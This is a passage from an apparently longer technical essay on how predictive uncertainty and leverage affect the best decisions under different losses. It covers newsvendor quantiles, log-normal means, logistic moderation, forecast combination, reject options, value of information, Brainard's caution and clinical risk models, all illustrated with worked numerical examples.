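The asymmetric linear loss in the house-price study is proportional to the size of the error, with different rates for overprediction and underprediction. Businesses face the same loss in the newsvendor problem from operations research, where a seller must order newspapers before knowing the demand, and unsold copies are worthless.

Suppose that each copy costs 1 and sells for 5. An extra copy earns 4 if demand turns out to be high enough to sell it and loses 1 otherwise. The seller should keep adding copies until the expected gain and loss are equal, which happens when

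4 × P(demand above the order) = 1 × P(demand below the order).

The probability that demand is below the order is then 0.8, so the best order is the 80% quantile of demand. For a price p and a cost c, the best order is the (p − c)/p quantile. *Use of Uncertain Additional Information in Newsvendor Models* (2020) calls this ratio the critical fractile.

For a normal predictive distribution, the 80% quantile is the mean plus 0.84 standard deviations. If the running example's outcomes are demand in thousands of copies, the seller should order 4.7 thousand at x = 3 and 12.0 thousand at x = 10. If each copy costs 4 instead of 1, the right quantile is 20%, and the order at x = 10 falls to 8.6 thousand. That is below the predictive mean, so high leverage doesn't always increase the order.

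| x* | mean | linex, a = 1 | 80% quantile | 20% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 19.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 | 15.6 |

A quantile's distance from the mean is proportional to the predictive standard deviation, and the linex forecast's distance from the mean is proportional to the predictive variance. From x = 3 to x = 10, the quantile's distance therefore grows by a factor of 2.3 and the linex forecast's by a factor of five.

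A seller who treats the fitted line as exact would use a standard deviation of 0.80 everywhere and order 11.0 at x = 10. That order would cover demand only 63% of the time instead of 80%. At x = 3 the same mistake would lower coverage only to 78%.

Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, study this mistake for a product whose demand varies around a constant level. Safety stock is the amount a firm holds beyond expected demand. If the firm estimates the level from M past periods and orders for one period, safety stock based on the noise alone is too small by a factor of √(1 + 1/M). This factor is √(1 + h*) for a regression with only an intercept, where the leverage h* is 1/M.

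The shortfall is worse if an order has to cover several periods, because the noise in different periods partly cancels but the error in the estimated level is the same in every period. For L periods the total has variance Lσ² + L²σ²/M. Prak and colleagues find that some textbooks add up the one-period variances as if the errors were independent. They estimate that the usual methods can leave safety stocks up to 30% too low.

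In a regression, the estimation error repeated in every period has variance σ²h* instead of σ²/M, so the problem is more serious at high leverage. For total demand over three periods at x = 10, the standard deviation is 5.6, and the right order is 35.6. Adding the three predictive variances gives a standard deviation of 3.4 and an order of 33.8. *A general method for addressing forecasting uncertainty in inventory models* (Prak and Teunter, 2019) extends the approach to other demand distributions by replacing the estimated distribution with a predictive one.

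Uncertainty about σ² raises the orders a little further, to 4.9 and 12.2, because the 80% quantile of a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom lies 0.98 scale units above its centre.

### Losses that treat both sides alike

If an unsold copy costs as much as a missed sale, the loss is proportional to the absolute error and the best forecast is the median. The predictive distribution for the five points is symmetric, so its median equals its mean and the forecast at x = 10 stays at 10.3. The same holds for the Student-t distribution, which is also symmetric.

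Gneiting describes a more general result that Clive Granger proved in 1969. If the predictive density is symmetric with a single peak, its centre is the best forecast under any loss that depends only on the size of the error and is smallest when the error is zero. For example, someone who wins a prize only for coming within 1 of the outcome should also forecast 10.3. The chance of winning is 39% at x = 10 and 75% at x = 3, but no other forecast gives a higher chance at either input.

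Symmetry alone doesn't make the mean the best forecast under that last loss. Suppose the forecaster again thinks the relation bends either down or up, with heights of 5.6 and 15.0 at x = 10, and considers the two equally likely after seeing the data. The predictive distribution has two peaks, with its mean and median at 10.3. A forecast of 10.3 comes within 1 of the outcome only about 3% of the time, compared with 19% for a forecast of 5.6 or 15.0.

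If the predictive distribution is not symmetric, squared loss and absolute loss can lead to different point forecasts. With the earlier probability of 58% for the downward bend, the best forecast is the mean, 9.6, under squared loss and the median, 7.8, under absolute loss.

Judging a forecast by a loss it wasn't made for can therefore favor a less informed forecaster. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset whose daily value has a strongly skewed distribution. One forecaster knew the process and always gave the true mean, while another forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the first had an average absolute error of 0.97 and the second had 0.96. A forecaster who gave the median had an average absolute error of 0.86.

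### Regressions on logged outcomes

Analysts often fit a line to the logarithm of an outcome such as price, weight or income, because effects on these tend to be proportional and a few values are very large. Suppose the five outcomes are natural logarithms of weights in grams. The forecast log weight is 4.0 at x = 3 and 10.3 at x = 10. Exponentiating gives 55 grams and 29.7 kilograms.

These numbers are medians, because the exponential function preserves the order of the outcomes, so half of the possible weights still lie on each side. The means are higher. At x = 10, a log weight one standard deviation above the centre corresponds to 7.1 times the median weight, and one standard deviation below it to about a seventh of the median. The increase is much larger than the decrease, which raises the mean above the median.

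For the exact value, multiply exp(y) by the normal density with mean m and variance V. The exponent is

y − (y − m)²/2V = m + V/2 − (y − m − V)²/2V.

The last term is the exponent of another normal density, centred at m + V, which integrates to one. The mean is therefore exp(m + V/2). The same average gave the linex forecast.

Leverage therefore affects the best forecast even under squared loss. The multiplier exp(V/2) is 1.5 at x = 3 and 6.9 at x = 10, so the mean weights are 80 grams and 205 kilograms. The noise contributes a factor of 1.37 at every input, and uncertainty about the line contributes a factor of 1.07 at x = 3 and 5.0 at x = 10. Correcting only for the noise would give a forecast of 41 kilograms at x = 10.

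Other losses move the forecast in other directions. For example, the absolute percentage error is the size of the error divided by the outcome y. Gneiting shows that the best forecast for this loss is the median of a distribution whose density is proportional to the original density divided by y. If log y is normal with mean m and variance V, this median is exp(m − V).

| loss | best forecast | x = 3 | x = 10 |
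|---|---|---|---|
| squared error | exp(m + V/2) | 80 g | 205 kg |
| absolute error | exp(m) | 55 g | 29.7 kg |
| absolute percentage error | exp(m − V) | 26 g | 0.62 kg |

The forecasts at x = 10 differ by a factor of more than 300, although they come from the same line, data and predictive distribution.

Statisticians also disagree about how to estimate the mean weight under squared error. If the true line is fixed and the sampling is repeated, the fitted height at x = 10 is too high as often as it is too low, but its exponential is too high on average, by the same factor of 5.0. An unbiased estimator must therefore divide by 5.0, which gives 8.1 kilograms, whereas the Bayesian calculation multiplies by 5.0.

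Someone who wants the smallest expected squared error must go further. Among estimates that multiply exp(x*ᵀβ̂) by a constant, the best is

exp(x*ᵀβ̂ + σ²(1 − 3h*)/2).

Fabrizi and Trivisano (2016), in *Bayesian Conditional Mean Estimation in Log-Normal Linear Regression Models*, trace this formula to a 1971 paper by Zellner, who derived it from a loss that divides the error by the true mean before squaring it. The formula gives 62 grams at x = 3 but only 320 grams at x = 10.

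This estimate has a lower expected squared error than the Bayesian one for every true line. At x = 10, its error is 0.96 times the square of the true mean, while the Bayesian estimate's is about 16,000 times. But an estimate of zero would have an error equal to that square, so the formula does better mainly because it stays close to zero, much like the Forster–Warmuth forecast. At a leverage of 5.1, the data provide little information about the mean weight, so the estimate depends on the forecaster's assumptions.

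The flat prior is a poor choice here because the exponential function turns very steep slopes into enormous weights. With the earlier normal prior on the slope (mean 0, variance 0.1), the mean weight at x = 10 is 9.8 kilograms instead of 205. Uncertainty still raises the forecast to 3.8 times the median under that prior.

### When the mean is infinite

The figure of 205 kilograms holds only if the noise variance is known to be exactly 0.633. If the forecaster estimates the variance, the predictive distribution of the log weight is Student-t, and the mean weight is infinite at every input, including x = 3.

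Very large weights are unlikely, but they make the average infinite because the density of a Student-t distribution falls as a power of the distance from the centre, while the exponential function grows faster than any power. Given the five points, the probability that the noise variance σ² is above 20 is about 0.8%. If σ² were 20, the multiplier at x = 10 would be e⁶¹, which is more than 10²⁶. Larger values of σ² are rarer, but the multiplier grows faster than their probability falls. More data makes the tail thinner, but the average stays infinite because the density still falls as a power for any finite number of degrees of freedom.

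Zellner pointed this out in a footnote in 1971. Fabrizi and Trivisano (2012), in *Bayesian Estimation of Log-Normal Means with Finite Quadratic Expected Loss*, show that many popular priors for the variance cause the problem. Informative normal priors for the coefficients don't help, because the problem comes from σ². Simulation doesn't easily reveal it either. As R-universe's *Bayesian Inference with Log-normal Data* warns, any finite set of simulated weights has a finite average, so a program will report a number even when the true mean is infinite.

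Linex loss has the same problem because it also requires the mean of an exponential, so every forecast has infinite expected linex loss under the Student-t distribution. Cain and Janssen avoided this by treating their predictive distribution as normal because it had more than 120 degrees of freedom. The normal approximation is reasonable near the centre, but it leaves out the heavy tail that makes the expected loss infinite.

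The simplest way out is to forecast the median, which is 29.7 kilograms at x = 10 and exists under any prior. A forecaster who needs the mean has to rule out very large noise variances more firmly. Fabrizi and Trivisano propose a generalized inverse Gaussian prior for σ², a family whose density falls in the upper tail like exp(−γ²σ²/2). Given σ², the mean grows like exp(σ²(1 + h*)/2), so the overall mean is finite if

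γ² > 1 + h*.

The condition depends on leverage, requiring γ² above 1.2 at x = 3 and above 6.1 at x = 10. With γ² = 4, the forecast would be finite up to about x = 8.3 and infinite beyond that.

The choice of γ matters a lot at high leverage. With γ² = 8 and the other default settings that Fabrizi and Trivisano recommend, the mean at x = 10 is 4.4 times the median. The software documented on R-universe sets γ² to 3 + 9h* by default, so that the variance is safely finite too. At x = 10 this makes γ² 48.9, and the mean is only 1.8 times the median. The software's default prior therefore gives large noise a lower probability the further out the forecast is, although the model has the same noise variance at every input.

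Fabrizi and Trivisano fitted a curve to the logged number of test cycles for 19 specimens in metal fatigue data and estimated the mean for three others under several settings of the prior. The settings gave similar distributions for the specimens with leverages of 0.09 and 0.14, but clearly different ones for the specimen with a leverage of 0.55.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log odds of an event, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't. A log odds of t corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is an S-shaped function of t and equals one half at t = 0.

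If the outcome is coded as 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, its mean is the probability of the event. The best forecast under squared loss is therefore the probability averaged over the posterior for the coefficients. Above one half, the logistic curve flattens as the log odds rise, so an error that lowers the log odds changes the probability more than an equal error that raises it. As a result, averaging pulls probabilities above one half down towards one half, and it pulls those below one half up.

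MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that classifiers should report this average, and called the adjustment moderation. No exact formula exists, but MacKay gave a simple approximation. If the log odds has a normal posterior with mean m and variance s², the probability is about

1/(1 + exp(−κm)), where κ = 1/√(1 + πs²/8).

The approximation replaces the S-curve with the cumulative normal curve that has the same slope in the middle. Averaging that curve over a normal distribution gives a flatter cumulative normal curve, and κ measures the flattening. When s² = 0, κ is 1 and the curve is not flattened.

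Leverage enters through s², the variance of the log odds. This variance is x*ᵀHx*, where H is the posterior covariance matrix of the coefficients, just as the variance of the line's height was in linear regression. A neural-network program by Nabney calculates this variance the same way for every kind of outcome, then adds the noise variance to it if the outcome is continuous or uses it to calculate κ if the outcome is yes or no.

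Suppose the log odds is 0.9(x − 3), so the event has an even chance at x = 3, and the posterior variance is 0.3 for the height at x = 3 and 0.2 for the slope. Four cases at each of the inputs 1 to 5 would give roughly these variances. The table compares the probability from the fitted line with MacKay's approximation and with a numerical calculation of the average.

| x* | log odds | variance | fitted line | MacKay | numerical average |
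|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% |

At x = 10, the fitted line gives a probability of about 1 in 550 that the event won't happen, while the average gives about 1 in 24. At this variance, MacKay's formula moves the probability slightly too far toward one half, but its result is much closer to the average than the fitted line's.

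Further out, the fitted probability approaches 1, but the averaged probability levels off at about 98%, the posterior probability that the slope is positive. This is because the event at a very distant input is almost certain if the slope is positive and almost impossible if it is negative.

Moderation never moves a probability across one half, since κ is positive, so a forecaster who only has to say which outcome is more likely will give the same answer with or without it. It does matter for rare events. If the fitted line gives a 1% risk and the log odds has a variance of 3.23, the average risk is 3.6%. A patient with unusual characteristics can therefore have a higher forecast risk than the fitted line suggests because the data contain little information about such patients.

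## Decisions that need the variance as well as the mean

Under squared loss, the best forecast at x = 10 is 10.3 whatever the predictive variance is. But the person who receives that forecast may also average it with another, reject it, pay for more data or decide which input to set. The right choice in each case depends on the variance, even though the loss is still squared error. The calculations use the same flat prior and known noise variance of 0.633 unless stated otherwise.

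### Combining two forecasts

Suppose a second source forecasts 8 for the outcome at x = 10, and its errors have mean zero and variance 1. Someone who receives only the two point forecasts has no reason to trust one more than the other, and would probably take their average, 9.15.

Someone who also knows the variances can do better. Let w be the weight on the regression forecast and 1 − w the weight on the other. If the two errors are independent, the combined forecast has error variance

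3.86w² + (1 − w)².

The error variance is smallest when the weights are proportional to the inverses of the variances, which gives the regression a weight of w = 1/(1 + 3.86) = 0.21. The combined forecast is then 8.5, with an error variance of 0.79. The plain average has an error variance of 1.22, which is worse than ignoring the regression. At x = 3, where the predictive variance is 0.76, the regression forecast would get a weight of 57%.

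Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and concluded that the combination can have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. They based the weights on each set's past errors. The statistical software *Bates/Granger (1969) Forecast Combination Approach* implements a version that weights each forecast in proportion to the inverse of its estimated mean squared error.

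Past errors are a poor guide if the new input is unusual. Predicting each of the five points from a regression on the other four gives an average squared error of 0.75. Weighting by that average would give the regression 57% at x = 10, for a combined forecast of 9.3. But the errors come from inputs between 1 and 5, where leverage is much lower.

The assumption of independent errors is suitable when the second source has direct evidence about the outcome itself, such as an early and inaccurate measurement of it. But if the second source is another forecaster who, like the regression, estimates the height of the true line, both errors include the noise in the new outcome, which adds the same 0.633 to each error variance. The weights should then depend only on the remaining variances, 3.23 for the regression and 0.37 for the other forecaster. This reduces the regression's weight to 10% and the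 combined forecast to 8.2.

With more strongly correlated errors, a weight can be negative, which *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* calls somewhat odd. Suppose the two errors have a covariance of 1.5. When the second source is too high, the regression tends to be too high by even more, so a regression forecast above the other one suggests that both are too high. The best weight on the regression is −0.27, and the combined forecast is 7.4, which is below both individual forecasts.

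### Declining to forecast

Sometimes a forecaster can decline to give a number and pass the case to a human expert or a better model. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, trace the study of this option to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on classification.

In Chow's setting, a wrong label has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a fixed loss c. If the probability of the event is p, predicting the event has an expected loss of 1 − p and predicting its absence has an expected loss of p. The forecaster should therefore predict the event if p is above 1 − c, predict its absence if p is below c, and otherwise abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter. With c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

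Uncertainty about the coefficients can matter here even though it doesn't change which label is more likely. In the earlier logistic regression, the fitted line gave a probability of 99.8% at x = 10, but the average over the posterior was 95.8%. If abstaining carries a loss of 0.02, a forecaster who uses the fitted line will predict the event, while one who uses the average will abstain.

For squared loss, Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, prove that the best rule is to forecast the mean if the variance of the outcome at that input is at most the cost of abstaining. Their rule treats the true relation as known. A forecaster who has only an estimated line should compare the cost with the predictive variance, and forecast if

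σ²(1 + h*) ≤ c.

With c = 1.5, the forecaster should make a prediction when the leverage is at most 1.37, which holds for inputs between about −0.4 and 6.4. At x = 10, predicting 10.3 has an expected loss of 3.86, so someone who receives only the mean and uses it loses 2.36 more on average than someone who abstains. A forecaster who used the noise variance of 0.633 for every input would never abstain.

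The penalty for abstaining is often hard to quantify, so Denis and colleagues also consider a forecaster that may abstain on a fixed share of cases. They show that it should abstain where the variance is highest, and they set the threshold using new inputs whose outcomes are not yet known. *Soft (Gaussian CDE) regression models and loss functions* (2012) also uses the variance to rank cases for rejection. In a linear regression with constant noise, ranking by variance is the same as ranking by leverage, so a clinic could choose which patients to refer to a specialist from their inputs alone.

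The rule is only as reliable as the estimated variance. Noskov and colleagues warn that a flexible variance estimate can be far off where there are few data. One common method estimates the variance at an input from nearby outcomes, weighted by a bell curve. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, nearly all the weight at x = 10 falls on the single case at x = 5. A single outcome has no spread, so the estimated variance is only about 0.02, and the forecaster would give a number with great confidence.

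Noskov and colleagues' remedy is to presume that the variance is too high unless the data show otherwise. They accept a forecast only if its estimated variance is below the cost of abstaining by a margin that grows as nearby cases become scarcer, and they reject any forecast with almost no cases near it. They consider rejecting a good forecast safer than accepting a bad one, which is a judgement about the application and does not follow from squared loss.

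In the five-point example, accounting for uncertainty in the estimated σ² gives a full predictive variance of 2.3 even at x = 3, so a forecaster with c = 1.5 should abstain everywhere. A bend in the true relation would also narrow the range of x where forecasting is acceptable. With the downward bend described earlier, the expected squared error at x = 6.4 is about 2.4 rather than 1.5.

### Paying for more data

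A forecaster who doubts the forecast at x = 10 may be able to observe an outcome there before forecasting the next one. That observation adds one to the effective sample size, 1/h*, so the leverage falls from h* to h*/(1 + h*). Here it falls from 5.1 to 0.84, and the predictive variance falls from 3.86 to 1.16. An observation at x = 3 would reduce the predictive variance there only from 0.76 to 0.74.

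Value-of-information analysis can show whether the observation is worth its cost. Raiffa, Schlaifer and others developed these methods in the mid-twentieth century to help decide whether to run an experiment and how large to make it (Parsons and Bao, 2018, *The Value of Information in Retrospect*). The expected value of an observation is the expected loss of the best decision without it, minus the expected loss of the best decision with it. The observation is worth making if its expected value exceeds its cost.

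Under squared loss, the reduction in predictive variance from one observation at the new input is

σ²(h* − h*/(1 + h*)) = σ²h*²/(1 + h*).

Parsons and Bao show that the value of an observation under squared loss also equals the expected squared change in the estimate. Here, the difference between the new observation and the old forecast has variance σ²(1 + h*), and the forecast moves by a fraction h*/(1 + h*) of that difference. The expected squared change is therefore the square of the fraction times the variance, which is again σ²h*²/(1 + h*). At x = 10 it is 2.70, so the forecast typically moves by about 1.6.

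| x | variance now | variance after one observation | value if a forecast is required | value if abstaining costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 1.77 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 3.86 | 1.16 | 2.70 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 19.06 | 1.25 | 17.82 | 0.25 |

If an observation costs 1, a forecaster who must give a number should pay for one at x = 10 but not at x = 7. A second observation at x = 10 would reduce the variance by only another 0.24, so it wouldn't be worth the cost.

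The last column shows that the value of data also depends on the forecaster's other options. A forecaster who can abstain for a loss of 1.5 will do so at x = 10, so the observation reduces the loss there by only 0.34. For this forecaster, data are most valuable near x = 6.4, where forecasting and abstaining are equally good, and become less valuable further out.

An observation far from the data also protects against errors in the assumed shape, which the formula leaves out. With the downward bend, the forecast at x = 10 is too high by 4.7 on average, and one observation there would reduce this to 0.8. The expected squared error would fall from 25.95 to about 1.8, a reduction nine times as large as the formula gives.

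Parsons and Bao also use the value of information to check data already collected. They compare how far each observation moved the fitted line with how far they would have expected, given the other observations. In data on US employment from 1947 to 1962, the 1951 observation moved the fit more than two and a half times as much as expected. The 1962 observation was the second most influential, but its influence was about as large as expected from its position among the inputs.

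### Choosing the input

Many decisions involve setting x, as when a central bank sets an interest rate to bring inflation to a target or a doctor sets a dose to lower blood pressure. Suppose the target outcome is 10.3 and the loss is the squared difference between the outcome and the target. The fitted line reaches 10.3 at x = 10, so someone who has only the line would set x to 10.

Measure the input from its average and call the distance d = x − 3. Measure the target from the average outcome and call it t = 10.3 − 4 = 6.3. Let b = 0.9 be the estimated slope and v = 0.0633 its variance. The mean outcome misses the target by bd − t, and the predictive variance is 0.76 + vd², so the expected loss is

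(bd − t)² + 0.76 + vd².

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d = bt/(b² + v) = (t/b) × b²/(b² + v).

The first factor, t/b = 7, is the change in x that reaches the target on the fitted line. Multiplying it by the second factor, 0.93, gives the best change, 6.5. The decision-maker should set x to about 9.5 and expect an outcome of 9.8, short of the target. Stopping short adds 0.21 to the loss from missing the target but cuts the predictive variance by 0.43.

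Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that uncertainty about the response to a policy changes the best policy. Certainty equivalence, which lets a planner treat uncertain quantities as if they equalled their means, fails here because the choice of d affects the variance. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, presents Brainard's result as the exception to that principle. The 0.76 in the formula, which comes from noise and uncertainty about the average outcome, doesn't affect the best choice of d. Only uncertainty about the slope does, because d multiplies the slope.

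The size of the reduction depends on how many standard errors the slope is from zero. For the five points, the slope is 3.6 standard errors from zero, and the cautious move lowers the expected loss only from 3.86 to 3.64. If the estimated slope were 0.25, one standard error from zero, the line would reach the target after a move of 25.2. The best move would be about half that and would cut the expected loss from 41 to 21.

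Central bankers have taken the result as support for smaller policy changes. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes Alan Blinder's description of a policymaker who works out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do[es] less". According to the Banque de France, Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared the approach to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown strength.

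But the formula favours staying close to the data, which isn't always the same as doing little. If x were already at 10, the best decision would be to move it back to 9.5. A prior that favours shallow slopes can also make the best move larger. With the earlier prior on the slope (mean 0, variance 0.1), the posterior slope is 0.55 and its variance is 0.039. The line then reaches the target after a move of 11.4, and the best move is 10.1, compared with 6.5 under the flat prior. Shrinking the slope lowers the forecast at any given x above the average, so reaching the same target takes a larger move.

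The formula also assumes that nobody reacts to the decision-maker's caution. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) argue that this assumption fails for central banks. If firms and households expect the bank to respond timidly, their inflation expectations drift away from the target, and the bank has to react to that drift too. It can end up responding as strongly as it had first wanted to avoid, without bringing inflation back to target. They conclude that a bank would often do better to commit in advance to ignoring its concerns about uncertainty.

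### Seeking out uncertainty in order to learn

Someone who chooses repeatedly and learns from each result may have a reason to prefer high leverage. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A website that recommends articles, for example, can record clicks only on the articles it shows.

LinUCB, an algorithm that Lihong Li and colleagues introduced in 2010 for recommending news, fits a ridge regression to past rewards. It then chooses the option with the highest value of

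forecast + α√q,

where q is the option's leverage with the ridge penalty included, and α sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. The VAW forecaster uses the same q to pull its forecast towards zero.

In the version of the running example without a slope, the forecast is 4.0 everywhere, so the means give no reason to prefer x = 3 or x = 10. If outcomes are rewards, LinUCB with α = 1 and no ridge penalty scores x = 3 at 4.4 and x = 10 at 6.3, so it chooses x = 10. Someone who wanted to minimize the expected squared miss from a target of 4.0 would choose x = 3, where the predictive variance is lower.

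LinUCB's choice makes sense if there are more rounds. Trying x = 10 once doesn't lower the expected reward, which is the same at both inputs. If the result is high, the decision-maker can keep choosing x = 10, and if it is low, return to x = 3. With the flat prior, this adds an expected 0.63 to the reward in every later round. Trying x = 3 instead would add nothing, because an outcome at the average input gives no information about the slope.

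The bonus would be a mistake in a single choice, because it would add to the disappointment of the optimizer's curse and the decision-maker would have no later choice in which to use what they learned. The best α therefore depends on how many rounds remain. A policymaker who sets x every month also learns from the results, so the cautious move of 6.5, which minimizes the loss for a single period, may be too small over several.

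### Uncertainty in medical decisions

Health economists have debated for decades whether uncertainty should affect the choice of treatment. Claxton (1999), in *The Irrelevance of Inference*, argued that statistical significance should not determine the choice. According to the summary in *CMA or CEA?*, Claxton's argument is that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain that benefit is.

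The net benefit of a treatment is the extra health it provides, multiplied by what the health service will pay for a unit of health, minus the extra cost. Suppose a new treatment adds 0.1 years of healthy life per patient and costs £1,000 more than the old one, and the service values a healthy year at £20,000. The expected net benefit is £1,000 per patient. If its standard error is also £1,000, the difference isn't statistically significant, and with a flat prior there is a 16% chance that the new treatment has the lower net benefit.

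Keeping the old treatment until the evidence is statistically significant would cost patients an expected £1,000 each. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post on Claxton's paper, explains that the service cannot defer the choice because it has to use one of the two treatments in the meantime. Which treatment is current practice doesn't matter, because wrongly keeping the old one costs as much as wrongly switching.

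The variance does affect how much research is worth. If the health service could learn the true net benefit, it would go back to the old treatment if the new one were worse. This would save an average of £83 per patient, or about £830,000 over 10,000 patients, which is the most the research could be worth. If the standard error were £3,000, the service should still adopt the new treatment, but learning the true net benefit would be worth about £7.6 million.

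Later work at the University of York, where Claxton is based, qualified the rule for adoption. The university's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* explains that a service should sometimes withhold a treatment that it expects to be cost-effective, either because widespread use would make a valuable trial harder to run or because the service couldn't recover some of the costs of adoption if it later reversed the decision. The variance then matters for adoption as well, because adopting now gives up the chance to learn more first. According to the university, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has required analyses of this uncertainty since 2008.

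Claxton's rule requires an expected value, and therefore a probability distribution, which people may dispute. The economist Charles Manski proposed using only the range of effects that the data allow and choosing the treatment with the smallest worst-case regret. In *Positive tails and normative dogs*, Claxton replied that this gives the same choice as maximizing the expected value with the effect set to the midpoint of the range, and that Manski's method therefore assumes a distribution without stating it.

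The same argument applies to models that predict an individual patient's risk. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, consider a hypothetical model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy, tested on 600 patients. At a risk threshold of 10%, using the model has the same net effect as avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers. But the improvement isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), and a study would need four or five times as many patients to have a reasonable chance of reaching significance. Vickers and colleagues would adopt the model now and use the uncertainty to guide further research. They add that calls for more research often serve to put off decisions.

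In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (*BMJ*, 2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues call for models to report the uncertainty of each patient's estimated risk. They do not dispute that a point estimate can guide the immediate decision, and quote Vickers and colleagues in support of their case. Their reasons mostly concern other uses of the variance. Regulators and reviewers can use it to see that a model was built on too few patients, or to identify groups for whom the model is unreliable. It can also be a reason for a doctor and patient to set the model aside or look for more information. In one example, a model built on 500 heart attack patients estimated one person's risk of death within 30 days at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

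Riley and colleagues also argue that accounting for uncertainty can change the estimate itself. Suppose a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted model estimates his risk at 5.1%. Bootstrapping, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data, gives him an average risk of 4.7%, so he would decline.

This example is weaker than it looks. Averaging over a symmetric uncertainty in the log odds raises a risk below one half, as in MacKay's adjustment, but here the average fell because the resampled risks have a median of 4.3%, well below the fitted 5.1%. Their spread raised the average from 4.3% to 4.7%, but the shift in their centre lowered it by more. A standard use of the bootstrap would treat the gap between 5.1% and 4.7% as a bias in the fitting method and correct the estimate up to 5.5%. Averaging over uncertainty is still sound,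 but this man's decision depends on how one interprets the shift.

Telling patients about the uncertainty is more contentious. A 30% risk already means nobody knows whether a particular patient will be among the 30 in 100, and critics see a second layer of uncertainty as an unnecessary complication. Thomassen and colleagues cite findings that confidence intervals have little effect on how patients perceive their risk and can increase worry. Members of patient groups whom Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty, and one called disclosure ethically mandatory, but accepted that some patients would rather not know. Riley and colleagues don't recommend telling every patient by default.

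The value of an interval to a patient depends on the options available. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with other serious illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might ask for more tests. If the log odds are normally distributed with that interval, the average risk is about 2%, four times the stated estimate. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk were above 5% should therefore decline at either age if the only alternative is to do nothing. The interval matters to the younger man because he has more to gain from an early diagnosis, and a further test could show whether his risk is closer to 0.1% or to 10%.
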